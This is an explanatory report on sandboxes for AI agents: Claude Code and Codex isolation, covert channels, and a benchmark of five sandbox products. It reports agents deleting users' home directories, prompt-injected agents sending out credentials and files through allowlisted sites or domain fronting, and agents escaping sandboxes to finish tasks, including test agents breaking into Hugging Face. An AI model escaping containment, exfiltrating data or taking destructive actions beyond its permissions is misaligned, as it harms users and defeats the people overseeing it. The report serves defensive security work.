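# Sandboxes for AI agents that run code or control computers, and how to show whether they are intact

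## What an agent sandbox is, and what it means for one to be intact

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, devices, networks and credentials a program can reach. Browsers and phones have long run untrusted code in sandboxes, and software companies have recently begun to run AI agents in them too. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Some agents have low-level environment control, meaning they act on the machine itself through a terminal (a window for typed commands) or by operating the screen, mouse and keyboard. Without a sandbox, such an agent can do nearly everything its user can do at the same computer, including make mistakes.

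### One command on an unprotected computer

In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to tidy up an old code repository. The agent ran a single line in the shell, the program that reads typed commands and executes them:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm` deletes files, and the letters after it make it delete everything inside a folder without asking for confirmation. Three of the four targets are project folders, and the fourth, `~/`, means the user's whole home directory. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about such cases, recorded the command and the diagnosis the model gave after the damage. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the developer lost documents, family photos, the stored data of every application, and the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Without the keychain, Claude Code could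 no longer log in to Anthropic's servers.

The model produced a string of text, and the agent program, an ordinary process (a running program with its own memory), passed it to the shell. The shell replaced `~/` with the full path of the home directory and started `rm` as a separate process. For each file, `rm` made a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls programs' access to files, memory, devices and networks. It decides such requests mainly by the user account under which a process runs. `rm` ran under the developer's account, so the kernel had no basis for refusing the requests.

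@IT's *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇*, a Japanese article on Docker's analysis, explains how an agent can delete a home directory: the agent inherits all of the developer's permissions for the whole session, and no boundary separates the model's judgement from the shell's execution. The article lists three similar deletions between October 2025 and January 2026. Docker sells a sandbox for agents and picked the cases, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often such deletions happen.

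The account also allowed files to be read, not just deleted. Home directories usually hold credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a user or program uses to prove its identity to another system. A process that can read them and open a network connection can send them anywhere.

### What does the confining

Sandboxes differ in how much of the host, the machine and operating system they run on, the confined code can still reach. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, each container has its own files, process list and network but shares the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel may therefore expose the host to code in any container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the real hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start fast and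 use little memory. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, falls between containers and virtual machines. It is a program that answers most of the sandboxed code's system calls in place of the host's kernel. The lightest method runs the code as an ordinary process on the host and has the host's kernel apply extra rules to it, as Seatbelt does on the Mac.

In *SideKernel*, a paper on a sandbox for coding agents, Prasakis (2026) ranks containers below microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt against them, because the answer depends on the attack. A sandbox with strong kernel isolation can also still fail elsewhere. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products had all been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter its own engineers had written.

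### Two boundaries

However it is built, a sandbox must maintain two boundaries. The host boundary separates the sandbox from the host and protects the user's operating system, other programs and any files the user has not shared. The network boundary separates the sandbox from all other machines. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft, and it protects third parties from attacks that start there. Prasakis calls these the south and north boundaries, and adds that danger crosses the host boundary only outwards from the sandbox but crosses the network boundary in both directions.

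Neither boundary protects what the user has placed inside the sandbox. In a sandbox that lets the agent write to only one project folder, the December command would still have wiped that folder, but nothing outside it.

The boundaries also depend on each other. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, even if its file system is closed. If the network is closed but the file system is open, the agent can escape the sandbox and gain network access, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), for instance by altering a program that runs outside the sandbox. The limits must also apply to every script and program that a command starts, or the agent could escape by launching another program. Network limits usually combine an allowlist, which lists the only destinations or actions the policy permits, with a proxy, which relays traffic to those destinations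 and drops the rest.

### Why the sandbox must hold whatever the cause

A threat model is a list of the dangers a defence has to withstand. For an agent sandbox there are three, and the simplest is error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that tested whether a script would recognise the home directory as too dangerous to delete. The script did, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. Nothing in the machine confined the agent to the test area, so its clean-up followed the pointers and removed 48,218 files it should not have touched.

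An agent may also be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or a job application, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this problem may never be fully solved. A language model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from everything before it, with no inherent distinction between commands and data, whereas a database can keep them strictly apart. He therefore advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

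The available numbers support him. Anthropic reports that on one test of prompt injection, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after a hundred attempts by an adapting attacker. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told the agent to read cloud credentials and send them out. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. No filter caught the instruction because it came from the legitimate user. Both results are a developer's figures about its own product, though the second reflects poorly on it.

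An agent may also pursue its task by means nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Agents have also done this in practice. Anthropic says that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but does not say how many times. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

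Prasakis concludes that a sandbox has to hold against code with full privileges inside it, whatever the reason the agent turns hostile. That is the right assumption for designing a boundary, but some threats are harder to contain than others. A capable agent directed by an attacker might find a kernel flaw that a faulty clean-up script would not. Surviving months of ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox would withstand an adversary.

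### The confinement problem

No one can close the boundaries completely, because of a problem Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The customer can prevent the program from reading any other data, but must also prevent it from passing on what it was given. Lampson defined the confinement problem as running a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. With an agent, the user is the customer, and the data might go to an attacker whose text the agent has read.

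In the cruder leaks on Lampson's list, the program sends its owner a message or writes a file that the owner can open later. Others use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the program's services, and encode the data in the amount. The subtlest use covert channels, which are paths that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and idleness while a second program measures how slowly the machine responds. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the project behind an early time-sharing system, describes a variant that uses storage. One process either fills a table that the whole system shares or leaves space in it, and another process, with no right to the first one's data, checks whether the table is full and can read full as 1 and not full as 0.

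Such channels may be very slow, but they can still leak small secrets. At one bit per second, a gigabyte would take about 250 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take less than five minutes. This is a strong reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox altogether.

Lampson wrote that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he called this rule quite impractical, since even asking the operating system for a file or processor time is a call that can carry a signal. His weaker rules allow calls if every program called is either trusted or also confined, and if the confined program's caller determines everything it puts into the remaining channels. Where that is too burdensome, one can cap how much information a covert channel carries. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor, roughly today's kernel, was possible, but doubted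 that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Agent sandboxes have a narrower goal. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a way to confine agent code on Linux, excludes side channels (unintended signals such as timing) and kernel flaws from its threat model. It also accepts that agents need to contact the servers where their models run, the registries from which they install software, and documentation sites. Without this access, a coding agent could not add a library to a project and usually could not run at all, so a useful sandbox always leaves some channel open.

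### Escape, leak and misconfiguration

An escape occurs when code in the sandbox gains access to the host or to a network that the policy denies it. For example, suppose a sandbox exposes a single folder and checks that the path of each file the agent opens is inside that folder. If the folder contains a link to a file elsewhere, and the sandbox checks the path before following the link, the agent can open that file.

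In a leak, data or effects leave through a channel that the sandbox keeps open. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose allowlist has to include Anthropic's own service. Anthropic learned from an outside report that hidden instructions in a shared file could lead the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. In Lampson's terms, the caller now determines part of what enters the channel, because it controls which account receives the data, but it still doesn't determine what the data are.

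Misconfiguration means that the policy in force differs from the stated one. For example, a company might tell its staff that the agent can access only one project folder, when the configuration file actually shares the parent folder. The sandbox then correctly enforces the wrong policy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists may let an agent reach files, system calls or commands beyond its intended privileges.

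A sandbox is intact when the stated policy is in force and nothing has crossed a boundary in violation of it. A misconfigured sandbox fails the first condition, and an escape violates the second. Whether a leak counts as a failure depends on the policy. In the Cowork case, the user's files were exposed, but Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly". That is correct if the policy was "contact only these addresses", but the sandbox failed if the policy was "the user's files stay with the user". The user cares about the files, but engineers can enforce a rule about addresses far more easily.

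### What a status indicator can answer

A status indicator is any part of an interface that shows the user the sandbox's state. It can show whether a sandbox is on, which policy is in force, and whether anything has crossed a boundary.

A sandbox being on does not show whether it is intact. The misconfigured sandbox with the wrong folder is on, and so is one that the agent has just escaped. Only the other two answers are relevant to sandbox health, which in this report means evidence about whether a sandbox is intact. The term comes from *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

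Evidence of which policy is in force has to come from the component that enforces it (the kernel, the hypervisor or the proxy) or from a harmless forbidden action that fails when tried, because a settings file records only what somebody intended. The evidence must also cover any helper tools that run outside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox no longer protects completely once the agent can use such tools. Some products include them by design, and for those products an indicator that describes only the shell's restrictions would be accurate but misleading.

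It is hardest to establish whether anything has crossed a boundary. Blocked attempts are easy to record, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends an immediate notification when a command tries to access something outside its limits. But a blocked attempt is evidence that the boundary held. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly at least produces wrong results, while one that leaks data will generally leave "no indication" that it has done so. Similarly, Anthropic says that when injected instructions lead an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the logs show a successful, authorised request.

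Isolation can make monitoring even harder. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that the software they use to detect attacks on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked that software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. An indicator can therefore report what it checked and that it detected no crossing, but it cannot establish that none took place.

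## The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both include a sandbox for a developer's own computer that doesn't rely on a virtual machine. A coding agent has to work on the developer's actual files with the tools already on the machine. Wiesen says in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine partly for this reason.

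The agent program turns the user's settings into rules, and the operating system applies them to whatever each command and its child processes do. Anthropic points out that the limits therefore hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

### macOS and Linux

On the Mac, both products use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. Codex starts each command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program with a profile, a list of rules that the kernel applies to each request the command makes. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an outside project's reading of an earlier version of Codex's source code, describes a profile that begins by denying everything. It then permits the command to start other programs and to write in the project folder, except in `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds the agent's settings. These rules are easy to get wrong without noticing. For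 example, `/var` is a link to `/private/var`, so a rule written for `/var` never matches anything and produces no error message.

Linux has no single equivalent, so the products combine several mechanisms. Bubblewrap, a small program, restricts access to files by using the kernel to create a mount namespace, a private version of the folder tree that applies only to the command. In the code OpenOxide studied, Codex makes the whole disk read-only in this private view, then makes the project folder writable again, and finally returns `.git` and `.codex` to read-only. If one of these protected paths is a link, Codex covers it with an empty device file so that the command can't follow the link to files elsewhere.

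With seccomp, a process installs a filter, and the kernel checks every later system call by that process and its children against it. Codex's filter blocks calls that open network connections or wait for incoming ones, and the call that lets one process take control of another. Before installing a filter, a process must set an irreversible flag that prevents it from gaining extra privileges. Bubblewrap may need such privileges, so Codex runs bubblewrap first, then sets the flag, installs the filter and starts the command.

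Claude Code cuts off the network differently on Linux, by giving each command a network namespace, a private set of network connections that leads nowhere. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the Unix socket of Docker, the container software, effectively has access to the whole host.

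Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up its own access to files without administrator rights. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), Codex used Landlock together with seccomp in November 2025. Codex now uses bubblewrap by default and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

### Windows

Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Users who want one have to run Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, where it uses bubblewrap. Codex also had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined its team in September 2025, so its Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent do anything. He found that none of the isolation tools in Windows suited a coding agent, so he combined several lower-level features instead.

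The first of these restricts writing. Windows gives every user and group a security identifier, and each file has a list of the identifiers with read or write access. Codex creates an extra identifier that belongs to no real user. It gives this identifier write access to the project folder but not to the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders inside it. Commands run under a write-restricted token. A token is a record of identity and rights, and this type makes Windows check every write twice. The user account must have permission, and so must at least one identifier on a short list in the token. That list contains the new identifier and "Everyone", so a folder that any user may change remains writable. Codex warns about such folders when it finds them.

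Blocking the network was harder. Wiesen first tried to do it without administrator rights. He set environment variables (values that programs read when they start) that sent web traffic to a dead address. He calls this protection "advisory", because a program can ignore the variables and open a connection itself. Windows Firewall would have been reliable, but its rules couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from the user's other programs. The current version therefore runs commands under separate local accounts that Codex creates, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. An administrator has to approve the setup.

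Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) has since introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in which developers declare the limits and Windows enforces them. Change notes republished by Navigara show that OpenAI was adding support for MXC to Codex in September 2026. MXC can't stop a command from connecting to services on the user's own machine, so Codex rejects a configuration that requires that. If the user hasn't set anything, Codex permits such connections under MXC, although it forbids them by default elsewhere.

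### One package installation, step by step

Suppose a developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox on a Linux machine, in the mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking. The developer wants a chart in a web page, and the model produces this command:

`npm install chart.js`

`npm` downloads JavaScript packages from a public registry. Claude Code checks the command against the user's permission rules, finds none that forbid it, and starts `npm` inside bubblewrap.

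Programs inside the sandbox can reach the registry only through the network proxy, which Claude Code runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. Claude Code uses environment variables to direct programs to the proxy. The first Windows version of Codex used them to direct programs to a dead address, but a program that ignored the variables could still connect freely. In Claude Code's sandbox such a program can't connect at all, because the kernel allows no other route. This also breaks some legitimate software, including most database drivers.

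The proxy compares the registry's name with the allowlist, which is empty at first. The connection waits while Claude Code prompts the developer, who can allow the registry for this session or permanently. In auto mode, a second model reviews the request instead.

With permission, `npm` downloads the package and writes it to the project folder, which the kernel allows. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, and an attacker may have tampered with one. Suppose such a script tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file in the home directory that the shell runs whenever it starts. If it succeeded, the line would later run outside the sandbox. But the script runs as a child process of `npm`, so it has the same limits, and the kernel blocks the write with the error "Read-only file system".

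If this makes the installation fail, the model sees the error and may propose rerunning the command without the sandbox. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer then gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". A developer who just wants the chart to work may well agree, and the script would then run with all of the developer's rights. If an earlier rule allows all `npm` commands, it also approves the retry outside the sandbox, so the developer doesn't see the prompt.

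Codex would have interrupted earlier, because by default it has no network access and must ask before running a command that needs it. The cloud version runs in containers on OpenAI's machines. Installation happens in a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex removes any secrets needed for setup before the agent starts.

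### What the defaults cover

The two products differ most in whether the sandbox is on by default. The table compares their currently documented defaults for local use.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | off until the user turns it on | on |
| Writable folders | project folder, folders the user has added, a temporary folder | project folder, temporary folders |
| Read-only inside the project folder | agent settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, Git hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.codex`, `.agents` |
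| Readable files | nearly all | nearly all |
| Network | no site without approval | off |
| Outside the sandbox | file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks, control of the screen | MCP servers, app connectors, control of a browser or the screen |

MCP servers are helper programs that give an agent more tools, such as access to a database. Hooks are commands that the agent program runs automatically at fixed points, such as after each edit. In Claude Code, hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full rights. A sandboxed command that could change the settings could add a hook, which Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox. The settings files are therefore read-only, even if a rule permits writing to them.

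Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop Claude's Read tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted sites does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. For users who want everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

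Codex's limits cover its built-in file operations as well as commands, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The exceptions in the table come from OpenAI's *Permissions*, which does not mention hooks and so does not establish whether they run inside the sandbox.

Both products let commands read nearly the whole disk, including most files with credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so users have to name them one by one. This makes the limit on network access more important. In Codex, turning on network access in the default mode removes that limit entirely unless the user also turns on the filtering proxy, which is off by default.

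### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. Users and administrators can change a setting to make it fail closed, so that Claude Code exits instead.

The documentation leaves it unclear whether the user learns of this. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation, Claude Code shows a warning before it continues. The current version describes the same fallback without mentioning a warning, although the sandbox menu shows missing programs. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. Claude has to run the command, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox and would succeed whether or not the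 sandbox works.

Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected policy. On Linux it shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled substitute. On Windows, Codex can fall back to a weaker mode that resembles Wiesen's first version if the setup with separate accounts fails, for instance because company rules forbid it. OpenAI's *Windows* says this mode has weaker network isolation because it again depends on environment variables instead of the firewall.

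Codex fails closed when it detects that it can't enforce a policy, but it treats the Windows fallback as enforcement even though the fallback's network block would not stop hostile code. Even with the sandbox on and a stated policy of "no network", a program can still connect by ignoring a few environment variables. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice has an entry for users whom Codex has switched to the weaker mode, which suggests that they can find out, but they would also have to understand what the switch means for their security.

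### When a command fails inside the sandbox

When the sandbox in Claude Code blocks a command, the model may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The permission mode determines how that request is handled. The user decides in manual mode, and a second model decides in auto mode. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without anyone's approval, while another mode denies every retry. Users can also turn off retries, but commands on a separate list of exceptions still run unsandboxed.

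That list exists because some programs, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. An exception can be much broader than it looks, because if it covers a program that runs scripts from the project folder, Claude can write a script there and have it run with the user's full rights.

Codex normally asks the user before running a command outside the sandbox. The user can hand these decisions to a reviewing agent, which checks requests for signs of data theft, credential searches or destructive actions. If the review itself fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. If the user has turned off approval prompts but kept the sandbox, Codex has to work within the sandbox's limits.

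### Fewer prompts, and what that figure measures

Both companies present their sandboxes as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many harmless actions tend to stop reading what they approve. The prompts then offer little protection but still slow down the work.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in internal use. It did not say how many people or tasks the figure covers, over what period, or what the comparison was. A large drop is plausible because Claude Code's automatic mode is designed to stop asking about most commands that run inside the sandbox. But a count of prompts can't show that the reduction was safe. That would require measuring how often harmful actions got through with and without the sandbox.

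It would also be useful to know whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Approving one now widens the boundary, for example by letting the agent contact a new site or run a command without the sandbox, so a careless click does more damage than before. People may still tire of the prompts if an agent often needs new sites. Allowing a site permanently reduces the number of prompts but lengthens the allowlist.

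### Why an allowlist can still leak

The proxy checks only the name of a site before permitting a connection. The content is normally encrypted, and the proxy does not decrypt it by default. But many useful sites let anyone store data. A developer might allow `github.com`, where programmers publish and share code, so that the agent can download code, but an agent under an attacker's influence could also upload the developer's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic gives this site as an example of a domain that is too broad. The Cowork leak described earlier worked in the same way, through Anthropic's own service. OpenAI likewise notes that its domain rules can't determine whether a permitted destination is trustworthy.

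The name may also be misleading, because the program inside the sandbox supplies it. In domain fronting, a program puts a permitted site's name where the proxy can see it and another site's name in the encrypted part of the request. If the same company hosts both sites, its servers may pass the data to the second one.

A proxy that decrypts traffic could compare the two names and inspect the content. Anthropic lets users supply such a proxy, and its own proxy has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic but does not filter content. Even with decryption, a filter would have to distinguish a developer's legitimate upload from a theft, and both may consist of the same files going to the same site.

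It is more practical to limit what can be stolen. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password or key, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts that the user has approved for that credential. If an agent sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient can't log in with it. However, this feature depends on the experimental decryption and protects only credentials. The agent can still read the source code and documents in the project folder because it needs them for its work.

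### Repaired flaws

Repaired flaws in both products have been in the code that chooses or passes on the rules, not in the kernel features that enforce them. Anthropic's documentation records two such repairs in Claude Code but describes them as changes in behaviour, without using the term "vulnerabilities".

One flaw was in how the proxy handled site names. It checked whether a name was on the allowlist, then connected to whatever address the name led to. Whoever controls a permitted name can make it lead to an address on the user's own machine, where services often accept local connections without a password. A sandboxed command could therefore have reached a service that the sandbox was supposed to block. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has looked up the address itself and refused the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. It skips this check when traffic goes through a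 company's own proxy, which does the lookup instead.

Codex has a similar check, but OpenAI says it reduces the risk without eliminating it. An attacker can change the address a hostname resolves to after Codex checks it and before Codex connects. To prevent this, Codex would have to connect to the exact address it checked.

The other change in Claude Code limited what a code repository can override in a developer's settings. A repository can contain its own settings for the agent, and the developer may well have downloaded it from a stranger. Before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings could permit retries outside the sandbox even if the developer's own settings forbade them. The developer's prohibition now takes precedence. A repository can still loosen some other limits, unless an administrator or the developer has configured the sandbox so that Claude Code ignores such settings.

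OpenAI fixed a bug in Codex version 0.170.0 that caused permission changes and child threads (subtasks that an agent starts) to lose existing sandbox restrictions, according to release notes reposted in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*. The entry does not specify which restrictions were lost or how often. Someone who checked only the main thread would have found the policy in force, even if a child thread was running without some of its restrictions.

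## Five sandbox products measured side by side

Many products that run agents' code on servers use containers, user-space kernels or microVMs, unlike Claude Code and Codex on a developer's own computer. These differ in which program handles the code's system calls, and therefore in what an attacker would have to break to reach the host.

### One file request in three sandboxes

Suppose an agent writes a Python script that opens a file named `data.csv`. The script makes the same system call in every sandbox.

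In a container, the host's kernel handles the call. It checks the call against the container's seccomp filter, if there is one, then looks for the file in the container's private folder tree and checks the permissions. If the checks pass, it gives the script a number that identifies the open file. The container software, often a program called runc, isn't involved in the call because it only sets up the restricted view and starts the script. Containers are fast because the script calls the host's kernel directly, but that kernel controls the whole machine.

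A stricter filter would expose less of the kernel but would break programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites counts of 15 different system calls for a trivial Linux program and 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. Nobody knows in advance what software an agent will install, so its filter has to allow many system calls.

gVisor's user-space kernel is called the Sentry, and it reimplements much of Linux in the programming language Go. gVisor intercepts the script's call and passes it to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own records. The Sentry can answer for files that exist only inside the sandbox, but according to gVisor's documentation it can't open files on the host directly. For those it asks a separate process, the Gofer, which can open only what the sandbox's configuration exposes.

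Many requests never reach the host. If the script requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry finds the number in a table and makes no call to the host. The Sentry does need some host system calls for its own work, but a filter limits them and the sandboxed code can't choose them. gVisor's developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to get out, and that the two share no code. Go also prevents many of the memory errors that are common in kernels. The disadvantage is that programs can't use Linux features the Sentry lacks.

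In a microVM, the machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles the script's request to read `data.csv`, which is in a file system on the microVM's virtual disk. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the host isn't involved. Otherwise the guest kernel requests blocks from the virtual disk by number, and the request leaves the virtual machine. KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, passes the request to a monitor, an ordinary process that imitates the guest's hardware. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon Web Services developed for its cloud, reads the blocks from a disk image, a file on the host that holds the whole virtual disk.

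The host therefore handles block numbers rather than the file name `data.csv`. Agache and colleagues, who built Firecracker, chose this design for security. File systems are large and complex, so letting guests open host folders would expose much more of the host's kernel than block requests do. The design is less convenient for a coding agent, because someone has to copy the project onto the virtual disk and copy the changes back, or the product needs another way to share files.

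Firecracker's design treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so an attacker who controls that kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor or in KVM. The developers kept the monitor small to make this harder. In 2020 it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, and it emulated only a handful of devices, while QEMU supported more than 40. A wrapper called the jailer also sandboxes Firecracker before the guest starts, in case the guest takes over the monitor.

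### Start-up time and memory

Ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start. In 2020, a Firecracker microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory overhead. Agache and colleagues measured the monitors separately and found that Firecracker used about 3 MB per microVM, Cloud Hypervisor (a related monitor) about 13 MB and QEMU about 131 MB. These figures exclude the guest kernel, which uses part of the memory assigned to the microVM. The short start-up time depends on a trimmed guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel took an extra 900 milliseconds in the same set-up.

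Disk access was slower because the 2020 version handled requests one at a time. A guest managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The developers expected to fix this. Such a limit could slow a coding agent, which may read thousands of small files when it installs packages or compiles a project.

gVisor doesn't have to boot a full Linux kernel or reserve memory in advance, and it can return memory to the host while it runs. However, the Go language adds overhead of its own, and so does intercepting system calls. How much depends on the method of interception. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on a physical machine, where it is generally fastest, and a method based on seccomp inside a virtual machine.

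Start-up time matters more for short jobs than for long ones. *Sandlock* gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python call, which may be too short to justify setting up a container or microVM. A 125-millisecond start-up takes two and a half times as long as that call, but is hardly noticeable if the agent then works for an hour. *Tracekit Box*, an agent sandbox that its developers describe in a 2026 paper of the same name, uses Firecracker because Firecracker starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

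### How the study worked

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that cover all three designs. Daytona uses containers set up by runc. gVisor is both a product and its own engine, the component that provides isolation. The other three use microVMs, each with a different monitor: E2B uses Firecracker, arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor and microsandbox uses libkrun. Both authors list fellows.tech as their affiliation, and Andronchik also lists orbitalab.dev.

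The researchers installed the five products on one physical server running Ubuntu and created each sandbox with its default settings. They assessed six things: how much of the host the engine exposes, what information about the host leaks into the sandbox, whether an operator can add further protection, which flaws are publicly known, how quickly fixes reach the product, and whether developers test the engine with automatically generated input. They did not combine the results into a ranking, because operators care about different things and a good score on one measure doesn't make up for a bad one on another. Their code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

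The study assumes a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own trusted machines. It excludes attacks between customers who share a machine, leaks through the processor's timing, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and the use of unpublished flaws. It also doesn't test known exploits, since a failed attempt would only show that one attack doesn't work. Because nobody tried to break out, the study describes how the engines are built and maintained but doesn't measure how well they resist an attacker.

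It also covers only the host boundary. It leaves network controls, secret handling and a full audit of default settings for a second part, which does not appear to have come out by October 2026. This is a large gap for agents, because the component that failed at Anthropic was a network filter.

### What the host's kernel is exposed to

The table shows four of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results. The first column of figures gives the number of different system calls each engine made to the host, for a simple job and a heavier one.

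| Product | Design | Different host calls | Filter on the engine | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Engine version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | microVM | 5 / 8 | on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 | unchanged for 471+ days |
| E2B | microVM | 13 / 13 | allows 55 calls | 7 | unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted, unknown in E2B's cloud |
| microsandbox | microVM | 22 / 25 | none | 11 | updated every 1–3 months |
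| gVisor | user-space kernel | 33 / 41 | allows 84 calls | 5 | no delay |
| Daytona | container | 57 / 62 | none | 11 | current |

The simple job printed a line of text, and the heavier one loaded two large Python libraries. Each job ran a hundred times. As their designs would suggest, the microVMs used the narrowest range of host calls and the container used the widest. The heavier job made little difference to the microVMs because the guest kernel handled most of the extra work.

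These counts describe normal operation. A hijacked engine could try other calls, and the filter determines which of them the host's kernel would accept. E2B's engine used 13 different calls in the tests, but its filter allows 55. In 2020, Firecracker's filter allowed only 24, according to Agache and colleagues, and also checked what a program could pass to each call. A count of allowed calls ignores such checks, so it is a rough guide to how strict a filter is.

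Neither Daytona nor microsandbox had a filter on its engine. This matters less in microsandbox, where the guest kernel and the monitor still separate the code from the host. Daytona runs code in containers, where the filter is the most important barrier, as Agache and colleagues point out. Daytona starts these containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's default filter and another protection called AppArmor. An operator can't restore either without changing Daytona's source code.

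A shared kernel was also visible from inside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for information that identifies the host. E2B and microsandbox revealed nothing, arrakis revealed the processor's name, and gVisor revealed the amount of memory and the machine's model. Daytona failed ten checks, revealing details that included the exact kernel version and the disks' serial numbers. None of these leaks is an escape, but an attacker can use the kernel version to work out which published flaws are worth trying.

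### Reachable does not mean exploitable

The 14 risky features in the table are parts of Linux that have been involved in attacks on the kernel or on containers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count a feature as reachable if a request from inside the sandbox reaches the kernel code that handles it. An attack on a reachable feature may still fail because the developers have fixed the flaw or another protection blocks the next step.

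A request in Daytona reaches the host's kernel, but in a microVM it usually reaches the guest's. An attacker who exploits the guest's kernel controls the guest and still has to get past the monitor. So arrakis, with 12 reachable features, isn't necessarily easier to escape from than Daytona, with 11.

Differences in the rights sandboxed code has within the guest may account for much of E2B's lower count. arrakis and microsandbox run the code with full administrator rights by default, while E2B's image is more restrictive. The study attributes the lower count to Firecracker's filter, which is doubtful because the filter restricts Firecracker's calls to the host and has no effect on what the guest kernel accepts from a program inside.

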